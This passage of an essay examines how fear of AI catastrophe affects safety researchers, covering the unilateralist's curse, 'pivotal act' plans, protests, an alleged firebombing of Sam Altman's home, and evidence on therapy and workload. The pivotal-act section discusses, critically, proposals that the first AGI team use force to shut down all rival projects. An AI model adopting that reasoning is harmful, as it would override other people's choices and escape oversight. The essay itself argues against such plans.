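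She should also use her average estimate of the existing chance rather than the one that feels right on her worst day. If she thinks 2% and 30% are equally likely, her average is 16%, and even the less harmful version of the plan loses 0.6 percentage points.

The danger grows when many people could carry out the same plan. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the plan is harmful, and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile. If they judge independently and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one will act is 65%. With 20 groups it is 88%. The group that goes ahead is likely to be the one that overestimated the benefits most.

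A group that notices nobody else has acted should ask whether the others saw a problem it missed. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that such groups should give weight to one another's judgement, for example by acting only if most of them agree. This would sometimes prevent people from doing good. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, when others who knew of the study had kept quiet. Many people now think he was right. But his leak is famous partly because it turned out well, so it doesn't show how such decisions usually turn out.

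### Plans to stop everyone else

Some people in the field have considered a far larger gamble, in which the first team to build safe AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force. They call this a "pivotal act", and argue for it because otherwise one of the other projects would eventually build an unsafe system and kill everyone. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had heard the argument from dozens of people by the time he wrote *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), and at least a dozen of them told him they weren't joking. Critch counts any violation of other people's property, or any threat of one, as force, even if nobody is hurt.

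He agrees that AGI is dangerous and that other projects might build an unsafe version, but he disagrees that the first team to build AGI has to stop them itself. Well before it had AGI, the team would probably develop abilities that surprised influential people outside the industry. It could demonstrate these abilities and let those people help bring in regulation.

Critch also thinks merely intending such an act does harm. A team that plans to shut down its rivals has to hire people who will tolerate hostility to the rest of the world, so other institutions won't want to work with it. As the team grows, members start to distrust newcomers who express ordinary doubts. Rivals learn of the plan from people who leave, fear for their own safety, and race harder. If the team does get a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them, so the plan would create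 a new deadline just when a rash decision would do the most damage.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes that many institutions share the work of making the world safe, instead of one taking a decisive step alone. It acknowledges that this would require solving many coordination problems. It also argues that humanity should have emergency means of disabling an out-of-control AI, but that AI companies should not be the ones to develop them.

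One reader replied that supporters of pivotal acts doubt that anyone can persuade the United Nations or a government to act, which isn't a logical error. If they are right, telling them to leave it to humanity doesn't give them a plan. Another reader questioned an assumption Critch shares with these supporters, that a safe AI project would have to stop other projects at all. This reader suggested that the project's AI might protect people in other ways, such as by quickly deploying vaccines against an engineered virus.

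The dispute is largely about how governments respond to evidence. Tobes recalls that by June 2023, 14 months after Critch's first post, the heads of leading AI companies had discussed extinction with world leaders and signed a public statement about it. A statement doesn't stop anyone from building AI, but someone who decided in April 2022 to rely on force, on the grounds that nobody in power would ever listen, would already have had reason to reconsider.

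### Breaking ordinary rules

Yudkowsky expects defeat, but in "Death with Dignity" he argues against abandoning ordinary ethics. He thinks people who believe they have found a case where breaking the rules would improve humanity's chances are usually wrong, often because it would not help at all. In his view, finding such a case should make them suspect their own reasoning.

In the example above, he expects people to overestimate the percentage point they would gain and underestimate the share of the existing chance they would destroy. If humanity does survive, it will probably be because people were gathering resources and watching for a lucky opportunity. An unethical scheme that damages their reputation therefore does harm in exactly the cases where there was still hope. He is more open to long shots that leave everyone else's work intact if they fail.

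He also suggests treating any increase in the odds of survival as an achievement, even if humanity still loses. If prospect theory applies here, this should make reckless plans less tempting, because a researcher who compares the future with defeat rather than survival sees each improvement as a gain worth protecting instead of seeing only a loss to escape.

One objection is that the possibility of unforeseen side effects can become an excuse for doing nothing. A person who dislikes breaking rules may look for harms only until she has found enough to justify inaction. That bias is real, and a rule that is right in general will sometimes be wrong. But someone who relies on exceptions has to recognise them correctly, and fear and tiredness make people worse at considering alternatives. Someone who thinks she has found an exception can at least describe her plan to several people who don't share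 her forecast. If the plan would work only as long as they never heard of it, she has a strong reason to drop it.

### When a public deadline passes

Campaigners take a different risk when they announce a deadline. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described how far emissions would have to fall by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C, and politicians and activists began to say that the world had 12 years left. In *Why Setting a Climate Deadline Is Dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned that if the deadline passed and the world looked much the same, people could stop trusting those who had announced it. They also warned that people who believed in the deadline might decide it was too late to act, or support drastic measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

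Climate change is an imperfect comparison for AI, because climate damage grows gradually and there is no single date at which action becomes useless. But a short AI timeline predicts a fairly sudden change, so a wrong date is more noticeable, though how much credibility the forecaster should lose depends on what they said.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of dangerous AI by the end of 2027, and a listener thinks it equally likely that this figure is right or that the true chance is only 5%. If no dangerous AI appears by then, the listener's confidence that the forecaster was right should fall from 50% to about 39%. If the forecaster had said 95%, it should fall to 5%. A forecaster who gives a probability like 40% can therefore keep most of her credibility when the event doesn't happen, provided people remember the probability.

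Forecasts of AI timelines often change. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027*, although the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was 2028. He later moved his forecast to around 2030, and in January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. By April he had moved his forecasts earlier again. He was updating his views on new evidence, as a forecaster should, but someone who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that the date meant nothing.

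People in the field disagree about whether timelines help persuade anyone. In the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines*, one side argued that careful forecasts had already drawn the attention of people in government who would otherwise have worked on something else. The other side doubted that timelines were a good way to convince the public or people in power. A campaigner could reduce the risk by saying what she would still want governments to do if AI took until 2040. Independent testing of models, for example, would be useful on a short or a long timeline.

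### Protest, threats and violence

Most people who campaign against AI do so lawfully. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco for more than two weeks, asking the company to stop developing more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in London and stopped after about a week for health reasons. A hunger strike can do permanent harm, but the strikers risked only their own health and could stop at any time. Members of the group Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, which can be illegal but isn't violent.

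Disruptive protest doesn't necessarily damage its cause. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after climate activists blocked a motorway around London for several days. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the rise, and the result isn't evidence about threats or attacks.

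Some people in the field have worried that despair could lead to violence. *Death and Desperation*, a short forum post, warned that talk of near-certain defeat could make violence look like the only hope to someone already lonely or depressed who dreamed of saving humanity. The post had a negative score when one reader upvoted it for raising an important point. Neither its author nor the readers knew what to do about the problem.

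OpenAI locked down its headquarters in November 2025 because someone once associated with Stop AI had expressed interest in physically harming its employees, according to a New York Times report cited in Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026).

The clearest case of alleged violence came on 10 April 2026. In an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Villalobos alleges that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw an incendiary device at two neighbouring houses owned by the head of an AI company. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) identifies the owner as Altman, who runs OpenAI. The device set fire to a gate, and nobody reported an injury. The man then allegedly went to the company's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and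 kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

Officers found a document that, according to Villalobos, the suspect apparently wrote. It discussed "our impending extinction" and said that he had killed or tried to kill OpenAI's CEO. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that state prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, among other crimes, with penalties from 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors brought two further charges. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, notes that a complaint contains only allegations and that the law presumes him innocent.

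Lawyers for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home say he was having a mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. This claim is not a court finding. It is also unclear whether he acted alone, because police were looking for a possible accomplice in June, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). On 8 July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

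The suspect had also posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. In December he wrote there that midnight was close and it was time to act, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages over about two years and had no other involvement. Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack.

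This evidence, if a court accepts it, will connect the attack with a belief that extinction was near. It won't show that the belief was enough to cause the attack, because many people hold the same belief and hurt nobody. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 43% of American adults, or more than 100 million people, were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

Violent acts appear to be extremely rare, though nobody has published a systematic count. Some incidents that might be included have no established connection with fear of AI. Two days after the fire, someone in a car appeared to shoot at Altman's home. Thubron (2026), in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*, reports that police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun, and gives no motive. The Associated Press has linked six deaths to a small group called the Zizians, some of whose members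 came from San Francisco Bay Area circles worried about AI. The best-known cases are an attack on a landlord and a shootout with border agents, and nobody has established that fear of AI was the motive.

Violence is so rare that it is very hard to predict from what people write. Suppose one in 100,000 people on a forum would become violent, and moderators notice 90% of those people and wrongly suspect only 1% of everyone else. Only about one in 1,100 of the people they suspect would become violent. Someone who writes that it is time to act is far more likely to be planning something peaceful, such as a petition, than an attack.

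## What reduces the harm without denying the risk?

Very few frightened people are dangerous, but many of them could use help. Greenberg criticises an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in which people weigh the evidence for a fear. The exercise does little for someone who weighed that evidence long ago.

Other parts of CBT don't depend on the forecast, so a researcher can use them without believing that AI is safe. She may also believe that she will miss something vital unless she checks the news every hour, or that she will fall behind if she takes Sundays off. She can test the first belief by checking once a day for two weeks and writing down any problems the delay caused, and the second by comparing how much she finishes in weeks with and without a free Sunday.

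### Accepting a danger without giving up

Greenberg recommends acceptance, which he distinguishes from resignation. As Rodriguez summarises it, a person stops mentally rebelling against the facts so that she can act on them. Greenberg's model is a patient with a probably fatal illness who accepts the odds and does everything she can to improve them. He also mentions his grandfather, who had good reason to fear that the Nazis would take over the world and went to fight them. Greenberg acknowledges that fear has disabled other people in such situations.

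Rodriguez has found it helpful to let herself feel sad about the possible futures in which nothing she does could matter, and then act as if she lives in one where her work could make a difference. This is a sensible way to direct attention, but it can lead to a bad plan if someone keeps adding convenient assumptions. Suppose a project helps only if AI arrives after 2030, a government acts and a new method works. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the project has a one in eight chance of helping.

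Greenberg also asks people to imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel. Rodriguez had been drawn to the idea that constant fear was proportionate to the danger, but when she imagined the dial, she realized she would turn her fear down a long way, though not to zero. The exercise works because the size of a danger doesn't determine how much fear is useful. For example, a researcher might want enough fear to report a security flaw the same night, but none at three in the morning when there is nothing to report.

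Nobody seems to have published a trial of any therapy for fear of AI. The closest evidence comes from people treated for cancer, whose doctors can't truthfully tell them they have nothing to fear. In *Randomized Trial of ConquerFear*, Phyllis Butow, Jane Turner and colleagues (2017) studied 222 people who had finished treatment and were very afraid of the cancer returning. Some had five sessions of a therapy that taught them to redirect their attention, let worries pass without struggling against them, check their bodies at a sensible rate and pursue goals they valued. The others had relaxation training. Fear fell more in the therapy group, and some of the difference remained six months later.

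*Effect of Psychological Intervention on Fear of Cancer Recurrence* (Nina Tauber, Mia O'Toole and colleagues, 2019) combined 23 controlled trials. Treatment reduced fear by 0.33 standard deviations on average, so a randomly chosen treated patient would be less afraid than a randomly chosen untreated one about 59% of the time. Traditional CBT, which concentrates on the content of people's worries, reduced fear by 0.24 standard deviations. Newer therapies that change how people respond to their worries reduced it by 0.42. One example is acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people practise noticing unwelcome thoughts while acting on what they care about. This difference fits Greenberg's advice, although patients were not randomly assigned to one kind of therapy or the other across the trials.

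The results are weaker for people whose cancer is advanced. In the CanTalk trial, Marc Serfaty and colleagues (2020) offered CBT to half of 230 such patients who also had depression, and it did no better than usual care. Gary Rodin and colleagues (2018) had more success with *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully*, a few sessions in which patients talked about their treatment, their relationships, and death. Among 305 patients, those offered the sessions were slightly less depressed after six months than those who had usual care.

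Unlike an AI researcher, a cancer patient is also not expected to solve the problem she fears, and she doesn't feel guilty about other patients when she takes a day off. The trials therefore support acceptance as a treatment for fear, but they provide little evidence about guilt.

### Less news and more action

Some experimental evidence supports limiting how often people check for news. In *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress* (2015), Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. Participants felt less stressed in the week with the limit. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before an American election. Those who left became slightly happier but knew less about the news.

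That loss of knowledge matters more to a policy adviser than to most people. A team could solve the problem by having one member follow the news each day and phone the others if something needs action before tomorrow. Everyone else could then read a summary in the evening.

People who give up scrolling still need to rest. Greenberg suggests replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need and that they will be glad to have done, such as a walk or a call to a friend. He thinks people often make the mistake of replacing it with work, which leaves them as tired as before.

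Concrete work can also bring relief, as some of Greenberg's respondents found. This is plausible, since a person with a task has something to think about besides the danger. But people who grew more anxious from the work may have left before the survey, and some respondents may have started working because they already felt better.

In a survey response that appears in the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges*, one person describes becoming convinced that effective altruism needed them and leaving a career working with children, which had made them happy. They were unproductive and unhappy for years afterwards, and found they could no longer do their old job as well. They would pay about a third of their net worth to undo the change. They advise newcomers to add a project to their existing life and see how it goes before giving anything up.

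Whether people act together or alone may also matter. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 young adults for *Climate Change Anxiety and Mental Health*. Climate anxiety was associated with symptoms of depression, but less strongly among people who took part in collective action. The link was no weaker among people who acted alone, for example by recycling. The survey was done only once, so people less prone to depression may simply have been more likely to join a group. A trial could randomly offer newcomers to AI safety a place on a small group project either now or in three months, and compare their anxiety in the meantime.

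### Therapists and peer groups

The therapist Hannah Boettcher told 80,000 Hours that the type of therapy predicts little about how well clients do. It matters more whether a client trusts her therapist, feels understood and expects the therapy to help. If that is right, a therapist who knows about AI risk may be useful mainly because the client doesn't have to defend her beliefs. A therapist without that knowledge could do as well by accepting what she says about the risk.

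Boettcher's estimate that therapy has an average effect of 0.8 standard deviations compared with no treatment is probably too high. Pim Cuijpers, Eirini Karyotaki and colleagues (2019) examined 369 comparisons from trials of therapy for depression in *Was Eysenck Right After All?*. The average effect was 0.70, but it fell to 0.31 after they left out the weaker trials and corrected for unpublished results. Even on the lower estimate, therapy helps, though many clients will notice only a modest change.

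The field may already have more support than people realise. One directory lists 80 providers who work with effective altruists, and a chat channel for coaches and therapists has 122 members. Yet a coach with nearly five years' experience reports only about a dozen inquiries from the community outside conferences. People may not know these services exist or have trouble searching for one, as one person looking for a therapist did. Others may think they have no time.

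Peer groups cost less, and their members already understand the subject. They could also become another place to go over the same fears, which may strengthen friendships but increase anxiety. A commenter from another safety-critical industry described a format that might avoid this, in which people from different organisations met regularly to solve shared technical problems. The commenter felt less alone with a difficult problem because others were working on it too, although the groups were not intended as emotional support.

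### Rethink Wellbeing's course

The best-documented help for this community is the CBT Lab, an eight-week online course run by Rethink Wellbeing. Participants meet in groups of five or six for 90 minutes a week with a trained volunteer and do workbook exercises between meetings, which takes about five hours a week in total. They pay what they can. The organisation's operations lead recently suggested that the course can raise productivity by 4 to 8 hours a week.

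None of the reports behind this claim describes an untreated control group. In the 2023 pilot, 42 people reported gaining 5 to 9 productive hours a week. Rethink Wellbeing warned that the course might not have caused the improvement and planned a randomised trial for 2024. But in the study it registered that year, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of a Guided Online Self-Help Program*, participants chose among four versions of the programme. This design can suggest whether one version works better than another, but it can't show whether any of them works better than waiting.

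That gap is serious because people tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would have improved anyway. Harvey Whiteford and colleagues (2013) estimated that 23% of people with untreated major depression recover within three months. People with milder problems may recover faster.

The eight-hour figure comes from Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024). Participants reported working 2.7 hours a week more than before. They also judged themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the organisation counted as another 5.2 hours. Since 5.2 hours is 19% of about 27 hours, many of them were probably not working full time. Longer hours also count as an improvement on this measure, so a researcher who cut her week from 65 hours to 50 and started sleeping properly might count as less productive.

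Of the 59 people who started the 2024 course, eight dropped out and three didn't complete the later survey, so the results cover 48. If the other 11 gained nothing, the average gain falls from 7.9 hours to 6.4. A much larger share of the gain could come from ordinary recovery or from participants' wish to please a helpful group leader.

Rethink Wellbeing could run a fair test without much difficulty by randomly assigning people to its next course or the one after, and surveying both groups in the meantime. It would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, and about 150 people joined its programmes in 2024.

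### Changing the work

A wellbeing course can't help much if people return to an impossible workload. Fleming (2024), in *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions*, analysed a survey of 46,336 workers at 233 British organisations. Those who had taken part in programmes such as resilience training, mindfulness or wellbeing apps were no better off than colleagues who hadn't.

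Fleming compared people at one point in time, so the programmes may have helped people who started out worse off than their colleagues. The Wellbeing Research Centre at Oxford, where he works, attributes the slightly poorer wellbeing of some participants to this kind of selection. Volunteering was the only activity associated with better wellbeing, according to Fortune's *Workplace health benefits don't move the needle on improving employee happiness*, but happier people may be more likely to volunteer.

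Trials have a different problem, which is self-selected participants. In *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (2023), an earlier version of the study, Fleming discusses a trial of a mindfulness app that found benefits among people who had answered an email advertising it, but only about 13% of the workforce took part. An app that helps those who want it can still do almost nothing for the organisation as a whole.

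*Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Maria Panagioti, Efharis Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) combined 19 studies. Programmes for individual doctors reduced burnout by 0.18 standard deviations, while changes to their organisations, such as different schedules or lighter workloads, reduced it by 0.45.

The largest recent study of shorter hours also found less burnout. In *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (2025), Fan, Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries through six months of a four-day week on full pay. The employees' burnout fell and their job satisfaction and health improved, with no such improvements among employees at 12 comparison companies. On a scale from 1 to 5, average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38, according to Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually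 Measure* (2026). Scimex reports that hours fell by only about five a week on average, which means many people didn't gain a whole day off.

The companies volunteered, and employees may have exaggerated the benefits to keep their day off. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* adds that the study did not analyse company-wide productivity, though more than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week. The companies had spent about eight weeks beforehand removing unnecessary meetings and other wasted time. An organisation that cuts a day without doing this may only squeeze five days' work into four.

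Fewer hours may not be enough if people have little control over their work or fear losing it. *Does a Flexibility/Support Organizational Initiative Improve High-Tech Employees' Well-Being?* (Phyllis Moen, Erin Kelly and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 867 information technology workers at a large American company. Randomly chosen teams got more say over when and where they worked, and their managers were trained to support their lives outside work. Over a year, burnout and stress fell in these teams compared with the others. But the company announced a merger during the study, and the programme had few effects among people who joined the study after the announcement. This finding is weaker evidence than the main result because the merger wasn't part of the experiment, but it suggests that a supportive manager can't fully make up for an uncertain future.

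Tae Jun Kim and Olaf von dem Knesebeck (2016) combined studies that followed workers over time and found that the odds of later depressive symptoms were 29% higher among those who felt their jobs were insecure. But part of the link between bad jobs and poor health may exist because poor health leads to worse working conditions. Sonnentag (2023), in *A review on health and well-being at work*, points to studies in which people's health affected their later working conditions. A burned-out researcher may fall behind and then face a heavier workload, so she may need both treatment and a smaller project.

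### Short fellowships and small organisations

Most of this research took place in organisations that expected to have roughly the same staff a year later. The four-day week trial ran for six months, more than twice the length of a 12-week fellowship. Even a good course may come too late. If a fellow spends 40 hours on the CBT Lab over her first eight weeks and gains eight hours a week from then on, she gets back only 32 hours before the fellowship ends. Offering her the course before she arrives would make more sense.

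*Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy*, a short forum post, proposes building support sessions into every fellowship and making other services free to people in the field. Its guess at the total cost is about $300,000. If all of that went to the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places expected in 2026, each would get $120 to $150, roughly the price of one session with an American therapist. Group courses would provide more support for the money. Rethink Wellbeing once estimated that, at a larger scale, it could run its course for about $350 a person, or around $790,000 for 2,250 fellows.

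The post also suggests helping newcomers see that some of the worst scenarios require many separate things to go wrong. This repeats the evidence exercise, but it may suit a fellow who first read about extinction a month ago and hasn't yet weighed the arguments. The session leader would need to know the subject and be willing to say which scenarios still look likely.

For many fellows, the most useful change might be to hear sooner whether they will have work after week 12. Programmes could decide on extensions by week eight at little cost, although they would have less of each fellow's work to judge. They could also pay all fellows for four weeks after the programme ends while they look for a job. With a fixed stipend budget, that would mean a quarter fewer places. Someone who believes there is little time left to reduce AI risk may prefer to train more people, but should count the hours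 fellows now spend worrying and writing applications.

A charity with five employees can't run an anonymous survey, because staff would recognise each other's answers, and one person's sick leave removes a fifth of its workforce. But its director can quickly reduce the workload by dropping a project. She can also agree in advance when a busy period will end, and take her own days off, since staff are unlikely to trust a policy on rest if she sends messages at midnight. Nobody has tested these measures in AI safety, but they follow fairly directly from the trials on workload and control.

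### Would calmer people do less?

Some people resist all this because they think fear makes them useful. They have a point. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum, Justin Hepler and colleagues combined experiments on more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages change what people intend and do. But the messages were better at prompting a single action than repeated ones. Fear might therefore do more to persuade someone to sign a petition or apply for a job than to help her through her third year in that job.

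Guilt also motivates some work. *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, by Anja Van den Broeck, Joshua Howard and colleagues (2021), combined studies of motivation at work. People who worked to avoid guilt or shame had both good and bad outcomes. Believing the work was important was the best predictor of performance, and enjoying it was the best predictor of wellbeing. Most people in AI safety already believe their work is important, so they would still have that motivation if they felt less guilty.

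Rodriguez used to think that being kinder to herself would mean lowering her standards. Boettcher answered that a person can keep the same standard and still treat herself well when she misses it. In *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation* (2012), Juliana Breines and Serena Chen tested a similar idea with students who had done badly on a difficult vocabulary test. The students they encouraged to be understanding towards themselves studied longer for the next test. The study measured revision for a single test, not work over a career, but the result is the opposite of what Rodriguez feared.

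Courses that promise productivity could add to the pressure they aim to relieve. One reader asked Rethink Wellbeing whether participants would feel they had to show an improvement. Its programme manager replied that the promise of productivity attracts people, but that the course addresses their belief that they must be productive to be worth anything. In 2024, a fifth of participants reported feeling more committed to effective altruism afterwards and none reported feeling less committed, though people who dropped out may have felt differently.

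Some people probably would leave if they felt calmer, including a few who discover that guilt was their only reason for staying. The field would lose their work, though it might have lost it anyway when they burned out. For everyone else, Greenberg suggests trying other kinds of motivation on small tasks before relying on them for large ones. A researcher could write one report with a colleague, or promise herself a reward for finishing it, and see whether it turns out worse than the reports she wrote out of fear.
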